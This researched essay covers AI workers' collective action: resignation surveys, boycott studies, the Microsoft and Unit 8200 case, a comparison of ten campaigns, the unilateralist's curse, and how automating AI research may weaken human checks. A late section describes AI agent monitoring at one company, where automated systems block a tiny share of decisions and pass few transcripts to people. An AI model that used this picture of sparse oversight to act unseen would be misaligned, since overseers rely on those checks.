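For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked researchers what they would do if their organisation took on work they opposed. They contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey in autumn 2019. If their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

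Far fewer people resign than say they would. About a dozen left Google over Maven, while more than 4,000 signed the letter. Maven involved labelling drone images rather than building autonomous weapons, so the comparison with the survey is rough, but respondents could say they would resign without giving up a job. They were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and many may never face this choice.

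Sympathy was much more common. Zhang and colleagues found that 59% supported Google's decision to leave Maven and 9% opposed it. But researchers' objections depended heavily on the type of work. 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics. An agreement that covers any lawful use, like the one Google signed in 2026, may be harder to organise against than a weapons project because it includes work that many researchers don't mind.

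Most organised protest also stops well short of resignation. Of the 25 collective actions over AI in Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's archive, 19 included an open letter. Only one entry consists of strikes, which were held by food-delivery drivers in China.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers about objections from their own experience. They collected 115 survey responses in 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They found that an objection was harder to resolve if it called more of the employer's business into question.

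One engineer reported a possible fault in software that simulated construction cranes. Crane accidents had been in the news. His employer investigated at once and found a data-entry error. The same engineer worked on a program that rounded the coordinates of houses, and the rounding would have denied some people flood insurance. He suggested that the program flag borderline houses for a further check. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another engineer objected to his company's whole business, payday lending. He thought the founders would reply "Alright, leave, I guess" if he told them to shut down or lose him.

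Being hard to replace helped some workers. One engineer believed his project would fail without him because nobody else on it could write software competently. A contractor heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left. Others learned that the company had hired someone else.

Money and immigration status affected who could take the risk. One engineer could afford to leave because he had received a life insurance payment after his father died. Another pointed out that many Indian engineers in the United States must find a new job quickly after losing one or leave the country.

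Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their study can't show how common such concerns are. A later survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo gives some idea. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). The article adds that most would ignore an ethical problem if their job put them in a compromising position.

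### What consumer boycotts suggest

The best-known figures on how often companies give in come from Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University. His 2008 paper, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, covers boycotts of large American corporations between 1990 and 2005. Of 144 firms, 53 (37%) conceded to the boycotters' demands, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. His later study of 177 firms over the same years found a rate of about 25%, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011).

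Boycotts seldom hurt sales much. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King explains that many people keep buying from companies they denounce, and that others, such as animal rights activists boycotting KFC, were never customers. The amount of media attention was the best predictor of a concession, rather than the number of petition signatures. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, adds that attention had a larger effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined.

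Share prices may be part of the reason. A boycotted company's shares fell by an average of 0.7% for each day of national coverage. For a $10 billion company, that is $70 million a day, more than many disputed contracts are worth.

However, journalists may write more about a boycott because the company already looks likely to give in, so coverage could partly result from success. Newer evidence is less favourable to boycotters. Danye Wang, an accounting researcher, examined shop visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. She found that consumer pressure rarely works and that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have more power, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*.

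King himself suggested in 2017 that companies might do better to wait for the news to move on, because there were now so many boycotts. A company can also make what McDonnell and King call "prosocial claims", advertising its good works without addressing the complaint. Google's promise in 2021 to double its AI ethics staff may be an example, since Google did not reinstate Timnit Gebru. Counting promises like this as concessions will make protest look more effective than it is.

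### Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025

Microsoft's employees had objected to its government contracts for years. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan list letters against its work for American immigration authorities, its bid for the Pentagon's JEDI contract and a $479 million army contract. Microsoft went ahead each time. In June 2020, 250 employees asked it to cancel a contract with the Seattle police. Microsoft ignored that request but soon restricted police use of its facial recognition software. IBM and Amazon made similar announcements that month, during nationwide protests against police violence, so the letter was probably not the main cause of the restrictions.

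In 2024 a group of Microsoft employees called No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service) began campaigning for the company to end all its ties with the Israeli military. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In April Microsoft dismissed two employees who had interrupted its 50th anniversary celebration. In May it said its reviews had found no evidence that Israel had used Microsoft technology to harm people in Gaza.

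On 6 August, The Guardian and two other outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that the system collected millions of calls a day. Microsoft began another review. Protests followed at its American headquarters and at a European data centre, and the company dismissed more employees, including two who had joined a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith.

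On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's services. Reuters (2025) reports that the company had found preliminary evidence supporting the investigation, and quotes Smith as writing that Microsoft does not "provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians".

The press investigation was almost certainly the main cause. Employees had been asking for much the same thing for over a year, and Microsoft gave way only after journalists published specific evidence. But The Guardian's reporters relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents, so some employees may have achieved more by supplying information than their colleagues did by protesting. The protests could also have made the review faster or more thorough. Microsoft's internal messages from August and September would show how much its managers worried about the protests.

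Microsoft could also present the decision as enforcing its terms of service, which forbid this kind of surveillance, without taking a position on the war. This made the decision easier to agree to than the campaign's demand. The American Israelite's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* says the unit had quickly moved its data after the August report, reportedly to Amazon. The surveillance may have continued with little interruption. Microsoft also kept its wider relationship with Israel, and two weeks after Smith's announcement, rights groups published a letter urging it to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli authorities (Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025)).

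### Ten campaigns compared

The table below compares this case with nine others. The substitutes column shows whether the target could manage without the protesters.

| Campaign | Demand | Instrument | Cost of complying | Substitutes for the protesters | Concession | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Pause two types of experiment | Public letter | A few months' delay | Few, as they led the field | Yes | Pause ended as planned; official review lasted |
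| Star Wars pledge, 1985–86 | Keep universities out of the programme | Mass refusal | Prestige and some research | Plenty of other applicants | A rule on publicity at Cornell | Missile-defence research continued |
| KAIST, 2018 | No autonomous weapons without human control | Boycott | A public assurance | Few foreign academics of similar standing | Yes | Hard to verify |
| *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2018 | No closed-access journal | Refusal to submit, review or edit | The journal's income | Professional editors and other authors | None | None to test |
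| Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and avoid all warfare technology | Letter, refusals, resignations | Future military sales | Other engineers, for most signatories | No renewal, and a pledge on weapons | Google deleted the pledge in 2025 |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Reinstate Sam Altman | Threat of mass resignation | The directors' control of OpenAI | None for a whole workforce | Yes | Altman still runs OpenAI |
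| OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | Let former staff criticise the company | Refusal to sign, then publicity | Protection from criticism | Not relevant, as they had left | Yes | Hard to reverse |
| Microsoft, 2025 | End all ties with the Israeli military | Staff protests and a press investigation | Part of one customer's business | Other engineers, for most protesters | Some services withdrawn | Data reportedly moved to Amazon |
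| NeurIPS, 2026 | Equal submission rights | Refusal to review or submit | Rewriting a rule | Few, at short notice | Partial | New rule in force |
| Google's classified agreement, 2026 | Reject the agreement | Letters, then resignations | Sales, and perhaps government retaliation | Other engineers, for most signatories | None | None to test |

The number of protesters explains surprisingly little about which campaigns worked. Some 6,500 academics had signed the Star Wars pledge by May 1986 and more than 3,000 researchers signed the journal pledge, but 11 biologists won a worldwide pause and 50 academics won KAIST's assurance. The share of staff who protested explains little more. About 5% of Google's employees opposed Maven and won a concession, while about 5% of DeepMind's staff objected to military contracts in 2024 and got nothing. OpenAI's staff were an exception because 97% of them signed,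 which left the board with almost nobody else to run the company.

Being hard to replace helped OpenAI's employees, the biologists and probably the NeurIPS reviewers. The two mass pledges failed against targets that could find other people. But campaigns can succeed without this advantage. Google could have replaced most of the people who signed the Maven letter, and Daniel Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when he helped expose its exit terms, so he had no labour to withhold.

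**How much the target had to give up** fits the outcomes in the table best. KAIST, NeurIPS and OpenAI (over its exit terms) could each give protesters much of what they wanted without losing a product or a customer. OpenAI's directors gave up far more in 2023, but only when the alternative was losing nearly the whole staff. The engineers who spoke to Widder and colleagues describe the same pattern inside companies.

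Explaining outcomes by how much the target stood to lose by conceding risks circular reasoning, because a loss is easy to call small once the target has accepted it. The size of the loss also can't explain every outcome, because Google gave up Maven in 2018 but refused a demand in 2026 that would not obviously have lost it more in sales. The harm that managers expect from the protest matters too.

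**Publicity.** Nearly every campaign in the table got press coverage, including those that failed, so coverage alone isn't enough. Coverage seems to work better when journalists reveal something outsiders didn't know and the company finds hard to defend. OpenAI began releasing former employees within a week of Vox publishing its exit terms, and Microsoft acted seven weeks after The Guardian's report. But Google has kept Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, despite years of critical reporting.

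**Timing.** Google's employees began protesting against Maven about a year before the contract expired. In 2026 their public letter came out hours before Google signed. The NeurIPS critics objected more than a month before papers were due, when the organisers could still change the rule without disrupting the conference. Early pressure matters less if the target can change its policy at any time, as OpenAI could with its exit terms.

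Whether a concession lasts seems to depend on who can undo it. Google wrote its weapons pledge and could delete it without asking anybody. To reverse its concession, OpenAI would need a new signature from each former employee it had released. The biologists' precautions outlasted their pause because a government agency took them over.

Even a lasting concession may not stop the work if the campaign's target is only a supplier. The Pentagon found another company for Maven, and Unit 8200 apparently found another to store its recordings.

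Ten cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. Even four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, so at least six combinations would have no case. Several conditions also tend to occur together. For example, when a demand is easy to meet, the target can often agree to it quickly, before journalists lose interest.

### The campaigns nobody hears about

All these comparisons suffer from selection bias, because famous campaigns are not a fair sample of all attempts. The AI Incident Database relies on press reports. King included only boycotts that at least one of five national newspapers had covered. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan compiled their archive using only English-language searches, and 58% of the actions in the full collection took place at seven American companies. Combining the three sources would not solve the problem, because all of them leave out disputes that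 journalists missed.

Suppose employees at a hypothetical company raise 100 objections in private. Managers accept 40, and employees take ten of the other 60 to the press and win three, so 43 of the 100 objections succeed. At a second company, managers accept only five of 100 private objections, and employees again take ten to the press and win three, so eight succeed. A researcher who relied on newspapers would find a 30% success rate at both companies.

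Widder and colleagues found some of these hidden cases, which would not appear in an archive of protests. A machine learning researcher worried that a system for identifying people's faces would lead to surveillance and bias. He argued that the team was too small for the project and persuaded his managers to build a more limited system, which only checked whether two pictures showed the same person. His managers probably remember this as a staffing decision. Another engineer disliked a system for getting around spam filters and deliberately built it badly.

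Selection bias could also explain why the number of signatures seems to matter so little. A letter with 4,000 signatures is news whether it succeeds or fails, but people are more likely to remember one with 50 if it succeeds. This is partly why KAIST's critics are well known. Less than a year later, 45 researchers asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition software to the police, and Amazon went on selling it until the protests of June 2020. If most letters with few signatures fail and people forget them, having many signatures may help more than the table suggests.

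Researchers could reduce this bias by recording every open letter on the day it appears and checking two years later what the target had done. They would still miss private objections, which only companies can count. A company that logged each objection, the decision and the reason for it would have much better evidence than anyone has now, although it might not want to publish the results.

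## Does peer pressure still work as the field grows and AI does more of the research?

In 1974, eleven biologists won a worldwide pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, partly because few laboratories could do them. Far more groups can now build AI systems, the leading companies have thousands of employees, and AI does a growing share of their work.

### When one group can undo everyone's restraint

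Suppose n groups could each carry out a project, and each independently declines with probability 0.95. The probability that all of them decline is 0.95ⁿ.

| Groups able to do the work | All decline, if each does so with probability 0.95 | All decline, if each does so with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

If groups decide independently, restraint that usually holds among ten of them will almost certainly fail among 50, even if the newcomers are just as responsible. But peer pressure can make their decisions depend on one another. If all 50 follow a shared norm that has a 95% chance of holding, they all hold back 95% of the time. Real groups are somewhere between full independence and a fully shared norm.

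Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that good intentions don't remove the problem. In their model, each group wants what is best for everyone. It estimates the value of an action, such as publishing a hazardous result, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate is the true value V plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, then the chance that at least one of N groups goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)^N.

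Suppose the action's harm is as large as a typical error (V = −1, with a standard deviation of 1). A single group would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, and the more groups there are, the more optimistic that group is likely to be. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

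They recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. People can share their evidence, wait until the case for acting looks stronger, or defer to a law, a custom or a vote. With five groups in the example above, a majority vote would reduce the chance of a mistake from 58% to 3%.

The blog post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the unilateralist's curse depends on people naively following their own judgement. A researcher who could publish a result that nobody else has published should consider whether others had a reason to hold it back. Suppose 15 researchers each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a paper would do harm. If the paper is harmful and they all act on their own judgement, someone will almost certainly publish it. If they take one another's silence into account, those who think the paper is safe should publish it only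 about 15% of the time, and by the post's formula the chance that someone publishes it falls to about 43%. A majority vote would reduce that chance to under 2%, so even thoughtful researchers do better by consulting each other.

Conformity can also stop people who are right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Daniel Kokotajlo likewise acted alone when he described OpenAI's exit terms. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else. A sensible compromise is to ask for more agreement before an action that nobody can reverse, such as releasing a model for thousands of people to download, than before an employee's accusation, which the company can answer.

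One defector matters most when the work is easy to copy. Once one group publishes a model's weights or a hazardous result, the other groups' restraint achieves very little, which is why a single refusal from Paris was enough to defeat Szilard's plan in 1939. A defector matters much less when the work needs a leading team, huge computing power and years of maintenance. Fifty companies might be willing to build a frontier model, but if only five are able to, the first row of the table applies.

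The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse if any one person can block a project. If a company needed every senior researcher's consent to release a model, the most pessimistic researcher would decide, and the company would hold back too many useful models.

### How much displacement matters

Many disputes concern a contract, and Project Maven showed that the customer needs only one willing supplier. But switching suppliers takes time. After turning against Anthropic, the Pentagon expected to need about seven months to move its classified work to other companies' models.

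A refusal can therefore delay the work by months, and perhaps leave the customer with a worse product. The delay is useful if somebody uses the time to pass a law, for example, but much less useful if the work simply resumes elsewhere.

Refusing can even do harm if the replacement is less careful. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that one company pausing alone would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, and a company could use it to excuse almost anything. The argument is much stronger if an equally capable, less careful competitor is ready to take over than if that competitor is two years behind.

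### A larger and more divided workforce

Belfield predicted in 2020 that the supply of AI researchers would grow. He thought a larger community might be less united, because newcomers would not have spent years going to the same small conferences, but that university courses on AI ethics might make them more willing to act. He also warned that staff would lose bargaining power if companies moved from research to implementation, which may need less skill.

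The companies have grown. In November 2023, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) threatened to leave. The 330 OpenAI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 were about 3.3% of its staff, which implies a total of about 10,000. At that size, 747 people would be about 7% of the company, and a threat by 97% of the staff would need about 9,700 signatures.

Pay suggests that demand has kept up with supply for some researchers but not for everyone. Top researchers could earn millions in 2018, and by 2025 the most sought-after were getting pay packages worth hundreds of millions, according to Curi. Meanwhile, thousands of Google's workers have petitioned for protection against layoffs.

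One likely reason for this gap is that a good research idea improves everything a company does with its computers. For example, a researcher who makes a hypothetical $100 million training budget 2% more efficient saves $2 million. If the budget grows to $5 billion, the same idea saves $100 million. An engineer who maintains an internal tool is worth about as much as before, and may be easier to replace.

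A researcher in the first position doesn't need to collect signatures before threatening to leave. But a company can settle privately with a few such researchers, who may not want what their colleagues want. Individual appeals can also fail. Alex Turner's appeal to Jeff Dean did not stop Google's Pentagon agreement.

Ordinary engineers still have influence through the information they hold, even if they are easy to replace. The leaked documents about Unit 8200 would have been just as damaging if Microsoft could have replaced the leaker the next day.

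### How much of the work AI already does

In April 2026 Google said that AI generated, and engineers approved, 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026)). Anthropic put its figure at 80%. The share of engineers' labour that AI has replaced is lower than these figures, since writing code is only part of their job.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tried to measure how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. It drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026 and graded them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated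 on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

A separate copy of Claude did the grading, so the exact percentage may be unreliable. Outside researchers from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face hack, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Their estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

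### Does automation remove a human check?

Powerful people usually need many others to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a government can't antagonise its soldiers and police too much, because they could overthrow it or let somebody else do so. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, adds that officials and soldiers hold a government to account partly by refusing orders or carrying them out slowly. A government that could use AI in their place would need fewer people to cooperate.

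The same argument applies to a company. Suppose 200 engineers work on a project, and each has a 1% chance of exposing serious wrongdoing or refusing to take part in it. If they act independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will. If AI replaces all but 20 of them, the chance falls to 18%. Having many independent people who can object makes wrongdoing harder to hide, although it also makes restraint more fragile when any one of them can do harm.

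Anthropic's monitoring suggests that people may see little of the work AI agents do. According to 凤凰网, an automated system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, but passes only around 50 of the most urgent to people. The people who review those transcripts may be the only ones who know about a problem.

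The reply to this argument is that the remaining experts become more important. Programmers call a version of this Amdahl's law. When one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose AI does 80% of a project ten times as fast, and people do the other 20% at their old speed. A project that took 100 days now takes 28, and 20 of those are people's work. If those people stopped working, they would delay the project by a much larger proportion than before.

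There is good evidence for such bottlenecks. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity more than they raised firms' output. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Anthropic also found that human review had become its main constraint, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people still made most of the decisions about what to do, and that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better.

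But a bottleneck gives employees bargaining power only if few other people can do the work. Thousands of laid-off engineers can probably review ordinary code, while very few people can tell why a large training run is failing. A company also has the strongest reason to automate whatever is slowing it down. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

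Automation seems likely to concentrate leverage in a few experts before reducing it. For now, those experts may be harder to replace than ever, while most of their colleagues have less influence than in 2018. If AI takes over planning and review as well, the experts will lose their advantage too. Anthropic's figure went from under 1% to 26% in six months, so this period may be short.

### Borders

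Little is publicly known about similar pressure inside Chinese AI companies, and there is no well-documented case of their staff openly refusing military work or demanding a slowdown. The best-known protest by Chinese programmers, 996.ICU in 2019, was against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, and they organised it on GitHub, an American website. Chinese law requires every union to belong to a single state-backed federation, which rules out an independent union like the ones organising at DeepMind.

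The NeurIPS boycott showed that Chinese computer scientists can organise a large refusal quickly. But a national professional society called for it and an official funder backed it, so it provides little evidence about whether they could oppose their own employers or government. "Pacing the Frontier" doesn't help answer that question either. Four American companies employed all but 18 of its first 1,134 signatories, and Chinese researchers had little reason to sign a request to the US government.

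Competition from Chinese companies matters most for attempts to slow AI development, because an American company that slows down may lose ground to them. It matters much less when employees refuse Pentagon work, because the Pentagon is unlikely to give that work to a Chinese laboratory. The greater risk for American employees who oppose a military contract is that another American company will take it.

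National laws don't fully solve the problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even if everyone obeys their own country's law, a project can still go ahead in the country most favourable to it. Reis adds that several official policies in the United States and China put AI innovation ahead of governance.

### Shares and the incentive to speak

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 could make its employees either more or less outspoken. An employee who owns $10 million of shares and thinks a public warning would lower their price by 1% would expect to lose $100,000 by speaking out. That probably wouldn't silence someone that rich who thinks the danger is serious.

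Unvested shares are a stronger reason to keep quiet. If the same person is due another $5 million in shares over the next two years, dismissal could cost them all of it. Shares they can already sell have the opposite effect, because people who have turned them into savings can afford to leave. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks that companies offer top researchers. Companies that compete for staff with faster vesting may therefore be making it easier for them to resign.

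A stock market listing also changes what managers fear. Investors can sell as soon as bad news appears, and a company that misleads them about its safety practices may break securities law. But managers may also restrict what employees say to outsiders, because a careless remark could move the share price.

It is too early to tell which effect is larger. Anthropic did call for a way to slow or pause AI development together with its rivals while it was preparing to go public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). But a company can ask for joint restraint without giving up sales on its own. A better test would be whether Anthropic's employees criticise it as openly in 2027 as they did after Jacob Coxon resigned.

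### Turning a norm into a rule

Google employees complained in 2018 that they could not keep organising against every bad project. If their objection became a rule, they would not need to. A rule can remain in force after the organisers have left or lost interest, though how secure it is depends largely on who can change it.

| Kind of rule | Example | Who can weaken or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Google's pledge on weapons | The company alone |
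| Conference rule | NeurIPS's ban on research meant to make weapons more lethal | The organisers |
| Contract term | Anthropic's limits on military use | Both sides, or either when the contract ends |
| Union agreement | The right to refuse work that DeepMind's organisers want | The employer and the union together |
| Statute | California's SB 53 | Legislators or the courts |

Fewer people have to agree to a rule near the top of the table, so it is easier to win and usually easier to lose. A published policy can still be a useful first step. Safety reports, for example, began as a voluntary practice, became a promise that critics could use against Google, and then became a legal requirement under SB 53. Companies that already wrote them had less to lose from the law, and their competitors could not easily claim that writing them was impossible.

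Peer pressure can also work through institutions that researchers need repeatedly. After two studies in the early 2000s that some thought could help people make biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for that risk. Bostrom and colleagues note that the screening had no legal force. It could still work because scientists need journals to publish their research, and an editor can apply the same procedure to every paper without organising a new protest each time.

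The wording matters as much as the kind of rule. The clause on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's Pentagon contract, for example, added little to existing law and policy. Organisers should probably settle the definitions while many people are still paying attention, because the other side's lawyers will keep working on the text long after the signatories have gone back to their jobs.

Someone also has to notice when a company breaks a rule. Today that is often an employee, and automation may leave fewer employees in a position to notice. Outside inspectors could do some of this work, but only if they can report what they find. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access but redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could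 help other AI developers. A law could let a regulator see that evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.
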